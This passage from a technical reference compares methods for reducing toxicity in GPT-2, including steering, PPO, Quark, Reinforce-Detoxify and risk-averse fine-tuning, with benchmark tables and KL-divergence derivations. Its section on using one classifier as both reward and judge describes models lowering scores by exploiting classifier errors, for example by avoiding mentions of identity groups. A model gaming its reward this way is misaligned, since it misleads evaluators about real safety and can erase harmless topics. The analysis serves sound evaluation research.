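At low temperature, TIDE performs better than RAD, with the same toxicity and lower perplexity. At temperature 1, it reduces toxicity more than RAD but also reduces fluency more, raising perplexity by 83% compared with 48% for RAD. Saglam and Kalogerias did not measure diversity in either test.

DExperts barely works here, more because of the low temperature than because of the method. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the ratio between two words with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the program applies the temperature before it selects the nucleus, the nucleus will often contain only the most likely word, and the experts will have nothing to reorder.

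TIDE's toxicity probabilities of 0.003 and 0.000 should also carry less weight, because the method queries Perspective during generation and stops once the score is below 0.5, and the evaluation uses the same classifier and threshold to count toxic continuations. To check for this effect, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the low-temperature continuations with Detoxify, an independent open-source classifier. They compared TIDE with RAD at $\beta = 50$, the setting with the closest perplexity. On Perspective, expected maximum toxicity was 0.156 for TIDE and 0.209 for RAD. On Detoxify, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.114 and 0.121.

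## Benchmark results for training against a toxicity score

Training against a toxicity score is a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-2 generates continuations, a classifier scores them, and a weight update makes those scored as less toxic more likely. Steering methods need extra computation at every token, but the trained model generates text at its normal speed because it doesn't need an expert or reward model during generation. Unlike DAPT, which only trains the model on clean text, this method gives the model feedback on its own output, including toxic text.

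### From a score to a reward

The simplest reward for a continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$ is one minus its toxicity score, so a harmless sentence that scores 0.05 earns 0.95 and an insult that scores 0.90 earns 0.10. Nothing in this number depends on whether the text makes sense or follows from the prompt. A model could earn almost the full reward by answering every prompt with the same polite sentence. Researchers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the base model:

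$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose training has made the polite sentence 100 times as probable as under the base model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 100 = 0.46$, which cuts the reward from 0.95 to 0.49. The average log ratio over everything the trained model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p_\theta$ to $p_0$, written $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \| p_0)$.

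The distribution that earns the highest average $R$ has a simple form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a continuation that scores 0.9 for toxicity becomes about 3,000 times less likely relative to one that scores 0.1. But the formula has no threshold below which text counts as clean. A continuation that scores 0.15 becomes 2.7 times less likely relative to one that scores 0.05, although few readers would object to either. If the classifier gives slightly higher scores to some topic or dialect, training makes that topic or dialect rarer even where the text is harmless.

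### How PPO changes the weights

The classifier scores finished text made of randomly sampled tokens, so gradients can't flow from the score back to the language model's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead learns by trial and error, raising the probability of tokens that led to a higher reward than expected and lowering the probability of the others.

The expectation comes from a value model $V$, a second network that predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is

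$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before the token, $s_{t+1}$ is the text including it, and $r_t$ is any reward paid at that point. Suppose the value model predicts 0.7 after "My new neighbour is a". If the next word is "teacher" and the prediction rises to 0.9, the word has an advantage of +0.2. If the next word is "moron" and the prediction falls to 0.1, the advantage is −0.6. Most implementations also add in the prediction errors at later tokens, with decreasing weight. The classifier's reward usually arrives only at the last token, so the value model has to work out which earlier words deserve the credit or blame.

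PPO then adjusts the weights to increase

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(u_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the token and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model as it was when it wrote the current batch. The clip function replaces any value outside its range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token that had a probability of 0.10 adds nothing more to $L$ once it reaches 0.12, and a bad one adds nothing more once it drops to 0.08. This keeps a single lucky or unlucky batch from changing the model too much.

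Clipping limits how much the model changes in each round, but only the KL penalty limits its total change from the starting model. With clipping alone, a token's probability could rise by 20% in each of twenty rounds and reach about 38 times its original value.

### Quark's loop

PPO needs a second network and has many settings to tune. Lu and colleagues designed Quark to work with ordinary language-model training instead. Starting from GPT-2 Large, the program does the following:

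1. **Sample.** The model writes continuations for the training prompts. Perspective scores them, and each continuation goes into a pool with its prompt and reward.
2. **Sort.** The program ranks the whole pool by reward and cuts it into $K = 5$ equal groups, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token, a new symbol in the vocabulary, from $r_1$ for the worst fifth to $r_5$ for the best.
3. **Train.** The program draws examples from all five quantiles, puts the matching reward token in front of each prompt, and trains the model to predict the continuation.
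4. **Repeat.** The model writes new continuations with $r_5$ in front of every prompt. These join the pool, and the program sorts it again.

After training, users always generate with $r_5$. The training data still included toxic continuations, which the model learned to associate with $r_1$. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer could delete the low-reward tokens before releasing the model.

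They used 85,000 training prompts and ran 8,000 training steps of 128 examples each, with 16 rounds of fresh sampling. The whole process took about 100 hours of graphics-card time. The training objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\Big],$$

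where $D^k$ is the $k$-th quantile and $\beta$ is 0.05.

The quantiles are relative, so the reward token $r_5$ marks the fifth of the pool with the lowest Perspective scores, however toxic the pool is. If 3% of the continuations are toxic, they all fall in the worst fifth, and the other four fifths contain only non-toxic text, ranked by score. Training therefore continues to favour lower scores even when no toxic continuations are left.

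### Two directions of the KL penalty

PPO's penalty averages over what the trained model writes, and Quark's averages over what the base model would write. Suppose the base model gives four words a probability of 25% each, and training suppresses one of them while the other three share the remainder equally:

| Penalty (before multiplying by β) | Word cut to 0.1% | Word cut to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
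| PPO, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \| p_0)$ | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Quark, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \| p_\theta)$ | 1.17 | 2.89 |

Once the trained model has almost stopped using the word, PPO's penalty hardly changes, because the word no longer appears in the text it averages over. Quark's penalty keeps growing. It equals the logarithm of the factor by which perplexity rises on the base model's text, so using it is much like checking perplexity on a fixed text during training.

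The contrast is reversed for unsuitable new words. If training shifts 5% of the probability to a nonsense token that previously had a one-in-a-million chance, PPO's penalty is 0.49 and Quark's is 0.05. In theory, PPO should tend to produce fluent but less varied text, while Quark should keep more of the base model's variety but produce more odd words.

PPO's penalty discourages the model from giving the same answer to everything. It contains the term $-\log p_\theta$, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many texts. This protects variety in general but does little to keep any particular word in use.

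The penalties also differ in precision. PPO computes the log ratio only for sampled tokens, which gives a noisy estimate, while Quark compares the two models' probabilities for all 50,257 tokens at every position. Lu and colleagues suggest that Quark's approach may make training easier. In their experiments, a stronger penalty improved perplexity but slightly increased toxicity.

### PPO and Quark on GPT-2 Large

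Lu and colleagues tested both methods on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts study, with 25 continuations per prompt, and on WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas that neither method used in training.

| Model | Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 11.31 |
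| PPO | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 14.27 |
| Quark | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 12.47 |
| GPT-2 Large | WritingPrompts | 0.572 | 0.610 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 12.99 |
| PPO | WritingPrompts | 0.234 | 0.048 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 15.49 |
| Quark | WritingPrompts | 0.193 | 0.018 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 14.49 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, PPO raises perplexity by 26% and Quark by 10%. With DExperts, the toxicity probability on the same prompts was 0.128. The perplexities that Lu and colleagues list for steering methods come from the DExperts study and are not comparable with those for PPO and Quark.

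The two methods don't show the difference in diversity that theory predicts. Dist-2 falls from 0.85 to 0.80 with both. In 25 continuations of 20 words each, that means about 400 distinct word pairs instead of 425. Dist-3 falls by only 0.01, so the continuations share more short phrases but rarely whole stretches of text. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, Quark's penalty may be too weak for its direction to matter. Dist-n also wouldn't detect the suppression of particular words, where the two penalties differ most.

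The results on story prompts suggest that training changed GPT-2's writing in general, not just its responses to web sentences. The base model's toxicity probability is higher on story prompts than on RealToxicityPrompts, but Quark's is lower. If every prompt were equally likely to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from 3.7% to 0.07%. On story prompts, Quark has the same Dist-2 as the base model and 12% higher perplexity.

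How much toxicity falls on RealToxicityPrompts is less certain. Lu and colleagues took the base model's toxicity from the DExperts study but scored Quark and PPO themselves in early 2022, possibly after Perspective had changed. Quark reduces expected maximum toxicity by 63% from the DExperts base score, but by only 49% from the newer base score of 0.385 that Yidou-Weng and colleagues report.

Quark's lead over PPO is also uncertain. With 10,000 prompts, the gap between Quark's 0.035 and PPO's 0.044 is too large to come from the random choice of prompts alone. However, Lu and colleagues trained too few versions of each model to estimate how much results vary between training runs. They also implemented the PPO baseline themselves, and they describe tuning Quark's settings but not PPO's.

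Lu and colleagues' sample continuations show changes that the automatic measures don't capture. After a remark about being "into her", GPT-2 wrote about an abusive relationship, while Quark wrote about "a strong commitment to the relationship". After "At the same time, 37 percent say they", GPT-2 wrote about Trump's border wall and Quark wrote about a candidate for state Senate. In a sentence on President Obama and hate crimes, Quark had him promise that the law would be "applied fairly". Quark's continuations are fluent and harmless, but each one is blander or moves to a safer subject. They chose these examples, so the samples don't show how common such shifts are.

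### Reinforce-Detoxify and a reward model built for identity terms

Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims or gay people, because abusive comments mention them so often. A model trained against such a classifier may learn to avoid mentioning these groups. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to reduce this bias in the reward. They trained a BERT-based classifier on 1.8 million Civil Comments to predict whether a comment is toxic and, as separate tasks, the type of toxicity and the gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation mentioned. The idea is that a classifier trained to recognise identities is less likely to treat them as signs of abuse.

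The extra tasks raised the classifier's precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) from 0.83 to 0.89 and its recall (the share of toxic comments that it flags) from 0.71 to 0.90. Faal and colleagues report these figures for all comments combined, so the figures don't show whether false alarms on identity terms became less common.

Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, applies PPO to GPT-2 Small without a value model. For each prompt the program generates two continuations, one by sampling and one by always choosing the most probable token. The advantage is the difference between their rewards:

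$$A = R(y_{\text{sampled}}) - R(y_{\text{greedy}})$$

If the sampled text scores 0.9 and the greedy text 0.6, every sampled token becomes more likely. Comparing the two scores removes the need for a second network but gives all the tokens in a continuation the same credit. The weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty starts at 0.1 and changes by up to 1% per update, rising when the divergence is above a target of 18 and falling when it is below the target. This target allows the model to change a lot, since a divergence of 18 spread over 20 tokens means that the trained model makes its own tokens, on a geometric average, about 2.5 times as probable as the base model does.

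Perspective served only as the judge. On 2,000 non-toxic and 2,000 toxic prompts, with 20 continuations each, Faal and colleagues found:

| Method on GPT-2 Small | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.357 | 0.234 | 0.642 | 0.700 |
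| PPLM | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.606 | 0.657 |
| DExperts | 0.343 | 0.216 | 0.684 | 0.668 |
| DAPT | 0.287 | 0.139 | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.118 | 0.005 | 0.174 | 0.040 |

Toxicity falls very sharply from the base model, even on toxic prompts. The comparison with DExperts is less convincing because DExperts barely reduces toxicity here, although it cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large by three quarters in its own study. Faal and colleagues may have used a poorly tuned version.

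They measured perplexity on BOLD, a set of openings of Wikipedia sentences about people and religions:

| Prompts about | GPT-2 Small | Reinforce-Detoxify | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71.18 | 77.69 | +9% |
| Men | 73.49 | 76.22 | +4% |
| European Americans | 83.58 | 83.28 | 0% |
| African Americans | 83.44 | 78.23 | −6% |
| Asian Americans | 81.39 | 78.72 | −3% |
| Latino Americans | 81.12 | 74.17 | −9% |
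| Religion | 71.18 | 95.06 | +34% |

The rise for religion stands out. An average over all the prompts would have hidden it, since BOLD has only 639 religion prompts, compared with 7,657 on race. Faal and colleagues acknowledge the rise but don't explain it. The base model's figures for religion and women are identical to two decimal places, so one of them could be a copying error. The lower perplexities for three of the ethnic groups may reflect better text or merely more predictable text. Faal and colleagues state that diversity is comparable to GPT-2's, but their results table contains no diversity scores.

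The test without the KL penalty shows why PPO needs one. The model completed "Two Asian girls are talking about" with a few words on government, followed by the fragment "cour" repeated over and over. Another continuation repeated "the relationship with" until it reached the token limit. Neither continuation is toxic, so both earn a high reward. With the penalty, the text was mostly grammatical but often switched to office language. For example, the model continued "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with "advisor, guiding the team, and responsible for the team's budget".

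### Rewarding each sentence

A single reward at the end of a text doesn't show which part was toxic. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, therefore reward each sentence for the change in toxicity it brings. If $s(y_1, \dots, y_j)$ is the Perspective score of the first $j$ sentences, sentence $j$ earns

$$r_j = s(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - s(y_1, \dots, y_j).$$

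Suppose a continuation has three sentences, and its score is 0.05 after the first, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third. With a starting score of zero, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, so the second sentence receives nearly all of the penalty. The rewards add up to −0.55, which is the negative of the whole text's score. A single reward of $1 - 0.55$ differs from this sum only by a constant. Apart from any discounting of later rewards, the sentence rewards therefore leave the goal unchanged and only give the model more precise feedback.

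Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with PPO and both kinds of reward. They let each continuation run to 48 tokens, enough for more than one sentence, and averaged the results over three training runs. They measured toxicity as the highest score among four continuations, which is much lower than the usual maximum over 25.

| Method | Maximum toxicity over 4 continuations | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Output perplexity |
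|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 0.947 | 0.931 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 22.83 |
| PPO, single reward | 0.130 | 0.943 | 0.926 | 11.75 |
| PPO, sentence rewards | 0.081 | 0.949 | 0.932 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards reduce toxicity by 58% and raise perplexity by only 2%, compared with 32% and 23% for a single reward per text. This difference shows that part of the rise in perplexity comes from imprecise feedback, which leads the model to also change words unrelated to the toxicity, rather than from reducing toxicity itself. Sentence rewards require more calls to Perspective, one per sentence instead of one per text.

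The diversity columns are less informative. Wu and colleagues report them as averages over the four continuations, which suggests that they computed Dist-n separately for each one. If so, Dist-n measures repetition within a text and would not fall even if all four continuations were the same.

### Training on the worst continuations

PPO maximises the average reward, so many slightly cleaner sentences can outweigh a rare but very toxic one. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, aim at the rare cases. Their goal is the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward $R$ among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

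$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[R \mid R \le q_\alpha],$$

where a fraction $\alpha$ of the outcomes lies at or below $q_\alpha$. If nine continuations earn 0.9 and one earns 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.82, but the average of the worst two is 0.5.

The program generates a batch of continuations, ranks them by reward and updates the model only on the lowest-ranked ones. It starts with full batches, because a model trained only on failures has no good examples to learn from, and then gradually shrinks the selection. By the end of the experiment on Wikipedia discussion comments, it used only the worst 26 of every 128 continuations.

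Chaudhary and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO on GPT-2 Small, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic. They started both versions from a model they had fine-tuned on non-toxic text. The reward came from toxic-bert, an open-source classifier. The reward is not capped at 1, and higher values mean less toxic text. Perplexity in this study is fixed-text perplexity on non-toxic passages.

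| Model | Average reward | Reward on the hardest prompts | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Fixed-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.58 | 1.62 | 0.937 | 0.952 | 174.11 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 3.15 | 1.21 | 0.918 | 0.954 | 122.79 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.44 | 0.912 | 0.956 | 147.26 |
| Risk-averse PPO | 4.58 | 2.83 | 0.905 | 0.956 | 155.23 |

Risk-averse training improves the reward both on the hardest prompts and on average. Over three training runs, its reward on the hardest prompts was 0.27 higher than PPO's, a difference several times the standard deviation between runs. Fine-tuning on non-toxic text alone made the scores worse than the base model's, although DAPT improved scores in other studies.

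The fine-tuning stage, in which the model trained on text like the test passages, accounts for all of the improvement in perplexity over GPT-2 Small, from 174 to 155. Compared with the fine-tuned model, PPO raises perplexity by 20% and risk-averse PPO by 26%. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model worse at predicting even non-toxic human text, and more so when training focused on the worst cases. The test passages contain no toxic text, so the results don't measure how training changed the way the model handles rude or borderline language.

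Later work makes the amount of caution adjustable. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an extra input, so a user can choose a strict setting for medical advice and a looser one for fiction. They replace the ranking with an equivalent formula,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_\eta \Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\max(\eta - R,\, 0)]\Big\},$$

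in which a small network learns the threshold $\eta$. For the ten continuations above, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.9$, it gives $0.9 - 5 \times 0.08 = 0.5$, as before. Liu, Wu and colleagues report that one such model comes close to models trained separately for each risk level, in experiments ranging from Pythia-70M, which is smaller than GPT-2 Small, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

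Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, discard training examples that harm the finished model. They estimate how that model would differ if an example had been left out of one update. The estimate includes the effect on all later updates, because an example that looks harmful in its own round can still help in the long run. They found that filtering on this estimate made PPO learn faster and perform better in a toxicity-reduction task.

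### The same classifier as reward and judge

Lu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use Perspective both to supply the reward and to measure the result. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) also uses Perspective as its reward, and adds feedback from GPT-3.5. Chaudhary and colleagues use toxic-bert for both reward and evaluation. A low final score doesn't necessarily mean the text is less toxic, because the model can also lower its score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective misses veiled threats, training doesn't penalize them. If it overrates the toxicity of harmless mentions of a group, the model can improve its score in both training and testing by avoiding the group. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases.

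Scoring a model with a classifier it wasn't trained against can show how much of the improvement is real. Chaudhary and colleagues ran the published Quark model as a baseline and scored it with toxic-bert, where higher scores mean less toxic text. On the hardest of the RealToxicityPrompts, Quark scored 2.59, compared with 1.66 for GPT-2 Small and 2.56 for the PPO model trained against toxic-bert. Quark's gains therefore carry over to a classifier that played no part in its training. The test isn't perfect, since Quark is based on GPT-2 Large and Chaudhary and colleagues did not score an unmodified GPT-2 Large. The results of Faal and colleagues are consistent with this, as their model was trained against their own classifier and still did very well on Perspective. Human raters also judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's more often than the reverse.

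These checks make it unlikely that the large falls in toxicity come only from exploiting one classifier's errors, but they are weaker evidence against biases the classifiers share. Perspective comes from Google's Jigsaw unit, Faal and colleagues trained their classifier on comments Jigsaw released, and toxic-bert was built for a Jigsaw competition. Classifiers trained on similar comments may overrate the toxicity of the same dialects and identity terms, so their scores may agree because they share the same errors.

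Evaluating with a classifier unrelated to the reward can also be a poor test. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trains with PPO on RealToxicityPrompts against one hate-speech detector and evaluates with another, following a widely used software example. The second detector is called "da-electra-hatespeech-detection", where "da" is the language code for Danish, and a detector made for Danish may be unreliable on English text.

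## Experiments that vary the strength of detoxification

Nearly every detoxification method has a number that controls its strength, such as α in DExperts or β in RAD. Most benchmark tables list each method at only one setting, and a different setting would have given different results. Experiments that vary this number show how much fluency and diversity are lost with each further drop in toxicity. Their results can be compared with the smallest change to GPT-2's output that would remove the toxic text, which can be calculated theoretically.

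### The least possible cost

Under a toxicity reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best solution is the base model with each continuation reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The proof is short. For one prompt, a distribution $p$ over continuations $y$ earns

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

where $p_0$ is the base model. Write the reweighted model as

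$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the first formula leaves

$$J(p) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term is the same for every $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $p^*$ scores highest.

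Now suppose that a perfect classifier gives toxic continuations a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1, and let $\beta$ shrink towards zero. The toxic continuations disappear, and the others keep their probabilities relative to each other. If the base model writes toxic text a fraction $q$ of the time, every remaining probability grows by a factor of $1/(1-q)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_0) = -\ln(1-q).$$

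No method can remove all the toxic text while diverging from the base model by less than $-\ln(1-q)$. For any $p$ that produces only non-toxic text, the divergence is $-\ln(1-q)$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, and the second term is never negative.

With $q$ at 3%, roughly the lowest rate that fits GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability of 0.52, the cost is 0.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Spread over 20 tokens, that is 0.0015 nats per token. A program could reach this minimum by discarding each toxic continuation and drawing again, which would take 1.03 drafts on average. (These figures, and the others in this subsection, are this reference's own calculations.)

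The effect on perplexity would also be small. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 25.45 over GPT-2 Large's continuations. Removing 3% of them could raise the mean to at most 25.45 / 0.97 = 26.24, a rise of 3%, however predictable the toxic ones were. If toxic text is concentrated in a quarter of the prompts, which yield it 20% of the time, the limit is about 8%. DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and still left some toxic text. Most of that increase must therefore come from something other than removing toxic text, such as a faulty signal of what is toxic or steering that also changes harmless words.

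The argument depends above all on the assumption that the classifier is perfect. If a classifier catches all the toxic text but also rejects a tenth of the harmless text, the penalty rises from 0.03 to 0.14 nats. Filtering can also do harm when the penalty is small. If 1% of continuations mention some minority without being toxic, and the classifier rejects them all, the model stops mentioning that minority, but the penalty rises by only 0.01 nats.

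Real rewards also differ between texts that nobody would call toxic. If half of a model's continuations score 0.05 for toxicity and the other half 0.15, the best solution at $\beta = 0.1$ shifts the split from 50:50 to 73:27. This shift removes no offensive text, but its KL divergence from the original model is 0.11 nats, more than three times that needed to remove all of GPT-2's toxic text.

### Stronger steering in DExperts and RAD

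DExperts multiplies each word's probability by a ratio raised to the power $\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ magnifies every difference between the expert and the anti-expert, including accidental ones. Take the invented choice between "teacher" (50%), "woman" (30%) and the insult "moron" (20%), where the ratios are 2, 0.75 and 0.33. Lowering the insult's probability from $q$ to $q'$ costs at least

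$$q'\ln\frac{q'}{q} + (1-q')\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q},$$

which is the cost when the other two words keep their relative frequency.

| α | Probability of the insult | Cost with DExperts (nats) | Least possible cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.63 | 0.22 |

Raising the steering strength from 2 to 4 removes one more percentage point of insults. The least possible distortion barely rises, but DExperts' distortion rises by half because the steering keeps shifting probability from "woman" to "teacher".

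Liu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 real, non-toxic prompts and found a smooth trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. They tested a wider range on a related task, steering GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment with $\alpha$ up to 3.4 in each direction. They chose 3.2 for that task because, beyond it, each further loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in control. Changing $\alpha$ can also change the content. In the photo-booth example, where the man plays drums at $\alpha = 2$, the continuation at $\alpha = 1$ has him "go about his daily chores like a good girlfriend should".

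Deng and Raffel ran the most detailed sweep for RAD, varying both the steering strength $\beta$ and the number $k$ of candidate words at each step. In their results, plain GPT-2 Large has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.384, a toxicity probability of 0.257, a perplexity of 11.31 and a Dist-2 of 0.85.

| β | Expected maximum toxicity (k = 20) | Toxicity probability (k = 20) | Output perplexity (k = 20) | Dist-2 (k = 20) | Expected maximum toxicity (k = 50) | Output perplexity (k = 50) | Dist-2 (k = 50) |
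|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.81 | 0.267 | 16.86 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.232 | 0.042 | 12.57 | 0.81 | 0.233 | 17.04 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.81 | 0.183 | 17.62 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.81 | 0.146 | 18.97 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 15.93 | 0.79 | 0.112 | 23.63 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.76 | 0.099 | 32.84 | 0.79 |

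With $k = 20$, raising $\beta$ from 10 to 50 cuts the toxicity probability by more than four fifths, while perplexity rises by 4% and Dist-2 stays the same. At $\beta = 100$, only one prompt in 200 still led to a toxic continuation, yet raising $\beta$ to 300 increases perplexity by 46% and lowers Dist-2 to 0.76. Expected maximum toxicity keeps falling in that range because RAD continues to favour the lower-scoring of two harmless texts. The theory predicts this needless loss of fluency and diversity when the reward has no cut-off.

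The sweep also suggests that some of RAD's loss of fluency and diversity comes from its sampling rule rather than from detoxification. About half of the 21% rise in perplexity at $\beta = 100$ and $k = 20$, and all of the fall in Dist-2, is already present at $\beta = 10$, and doubling $\beta$ to 20 barely changes either number. Both numbers also depend on $k$, so the sampling rule is the likely cause. RAD always samples from the 20 most probable words, whereas the benchmark's plain GPT-2 uses nucleus sampling, which keeps a varying number.

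Deng and Raffel repeated the sweep on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found the same pattern, but a weaker effect. At $\beta = 100$, expected maximum toxicity fell from about 0.34 to between 0.22 and 0.23. They suspect the effect is weaker because the GPT-2 reward model misjudges partial texts from LLaMA, which splits words into tokens differently.

### Where Quark loses diversity

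Quark sorts the model's own continuations into five quantiles by toxicity score, marks each quantile with a reward token and trains on all of them. Lu and colleagues retrained it with parts of the procedure changed and measured the results on a validation set:

| Version of Quark | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
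| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| KL penalty estimated from single tokens | 0.194 | 0.038 | 13.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Training on the best quantile only | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Best quantile only, no reward tokens | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| New samples drawn with random reward tokens | 0.286 | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| New samples drawn from unmodified GPT-2 | 0.291 | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

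Training only on the best quantile gives by far the lowest toxicity, but it also produces much worse text than the other settings. If all prompts were equally risky, the share of toxic continuations would fall from 0.14% to 0.06%. Perplexity rises by 72%, and 25 continuations of 20 words each would contain about 215 distinct word pairs instead of 395. Dist-3 is higher than Dist-2, which means the model combines a small set of word pairs into new sequences. Repetitive text usually has low perplexity, so the high value here suggests that the repeated phrases often don't fit the prompt.

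The minimum-divergence calculation helps explain why this version is so destructive. Keeping only the best fifth of the base model's output produces a KL divergence of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats from the base model, more than 50 times the 0.03 nats needed to remove the toxic 3%. About 77 of every 80 discarded continuations are harmless.

But the standard version, which trains on all five quantiles, also generates text with the token for the best one, so a model that learned perfectly would write the same text either way. Its Dist-2 is nevertheless 0.79, so the damage must come largely from how the model learns. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits by memorising particular sentences from the best quantile. Their training schedule makes this plausible, since it draws about 64,000 training examples between rounds of sampling. If each of the 85,000 prompts contributes one continuation at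 the start, the best quantile holds 17,000 texts, and the model trains on each of them nearly four times before the next round. With all five quantiles in use, it trains on each text less than once on average. The lower quantiles also give the model continued practice at ordinary sentences.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Sampling new continuations more often, without adding training steps, reduced toxicity and increased diversity, because the model had more fresh text and less opportunity to memorise it. Few other settings improve both. Perplexity also improved at first, but worsened as toxicity became very low.

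One row in the table does not fit this account. Without reward tokens, training on the best quantile alone lowers Dist-2 only to 0.73 and leaves much more toxicity. The two versions should have produced similar results, because when every training example comes from the same quantile, the reward token is always the same and carries no information. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Until someone repeats the experiment, the drop to 0.43 is better evidence that diversity can collapse than that it always does.

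Dropping the KL penalty from Quark, by contrast, raises perplexity by only 4% and leaves diversity unchanged. PPO produced endless repetition when Faal and colleagues removed the penalty, but the two methods learn differently. PPO raises the probability of any text that earns a high reward, including text that the base model would almost never write. Quark imitates a pool of sampled continuations that includes the base model's own, which already keeps it close to ordinary GPT-2 text. The penalty's weight is also only 0.05, a twentieth of the weight on imitation.

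Lu and colleagues also varied the number of quantiles. Using more quantiles lowered toxicity but made the text slightly worse, the opposite effect to a stronger KL penalty. This fits the theory, since the best of $K$ quantiles is $\ln K$ nats from the distribution it came from, which is 0.69 for two quantiles, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten.

### A higher learning rate in UniDetox

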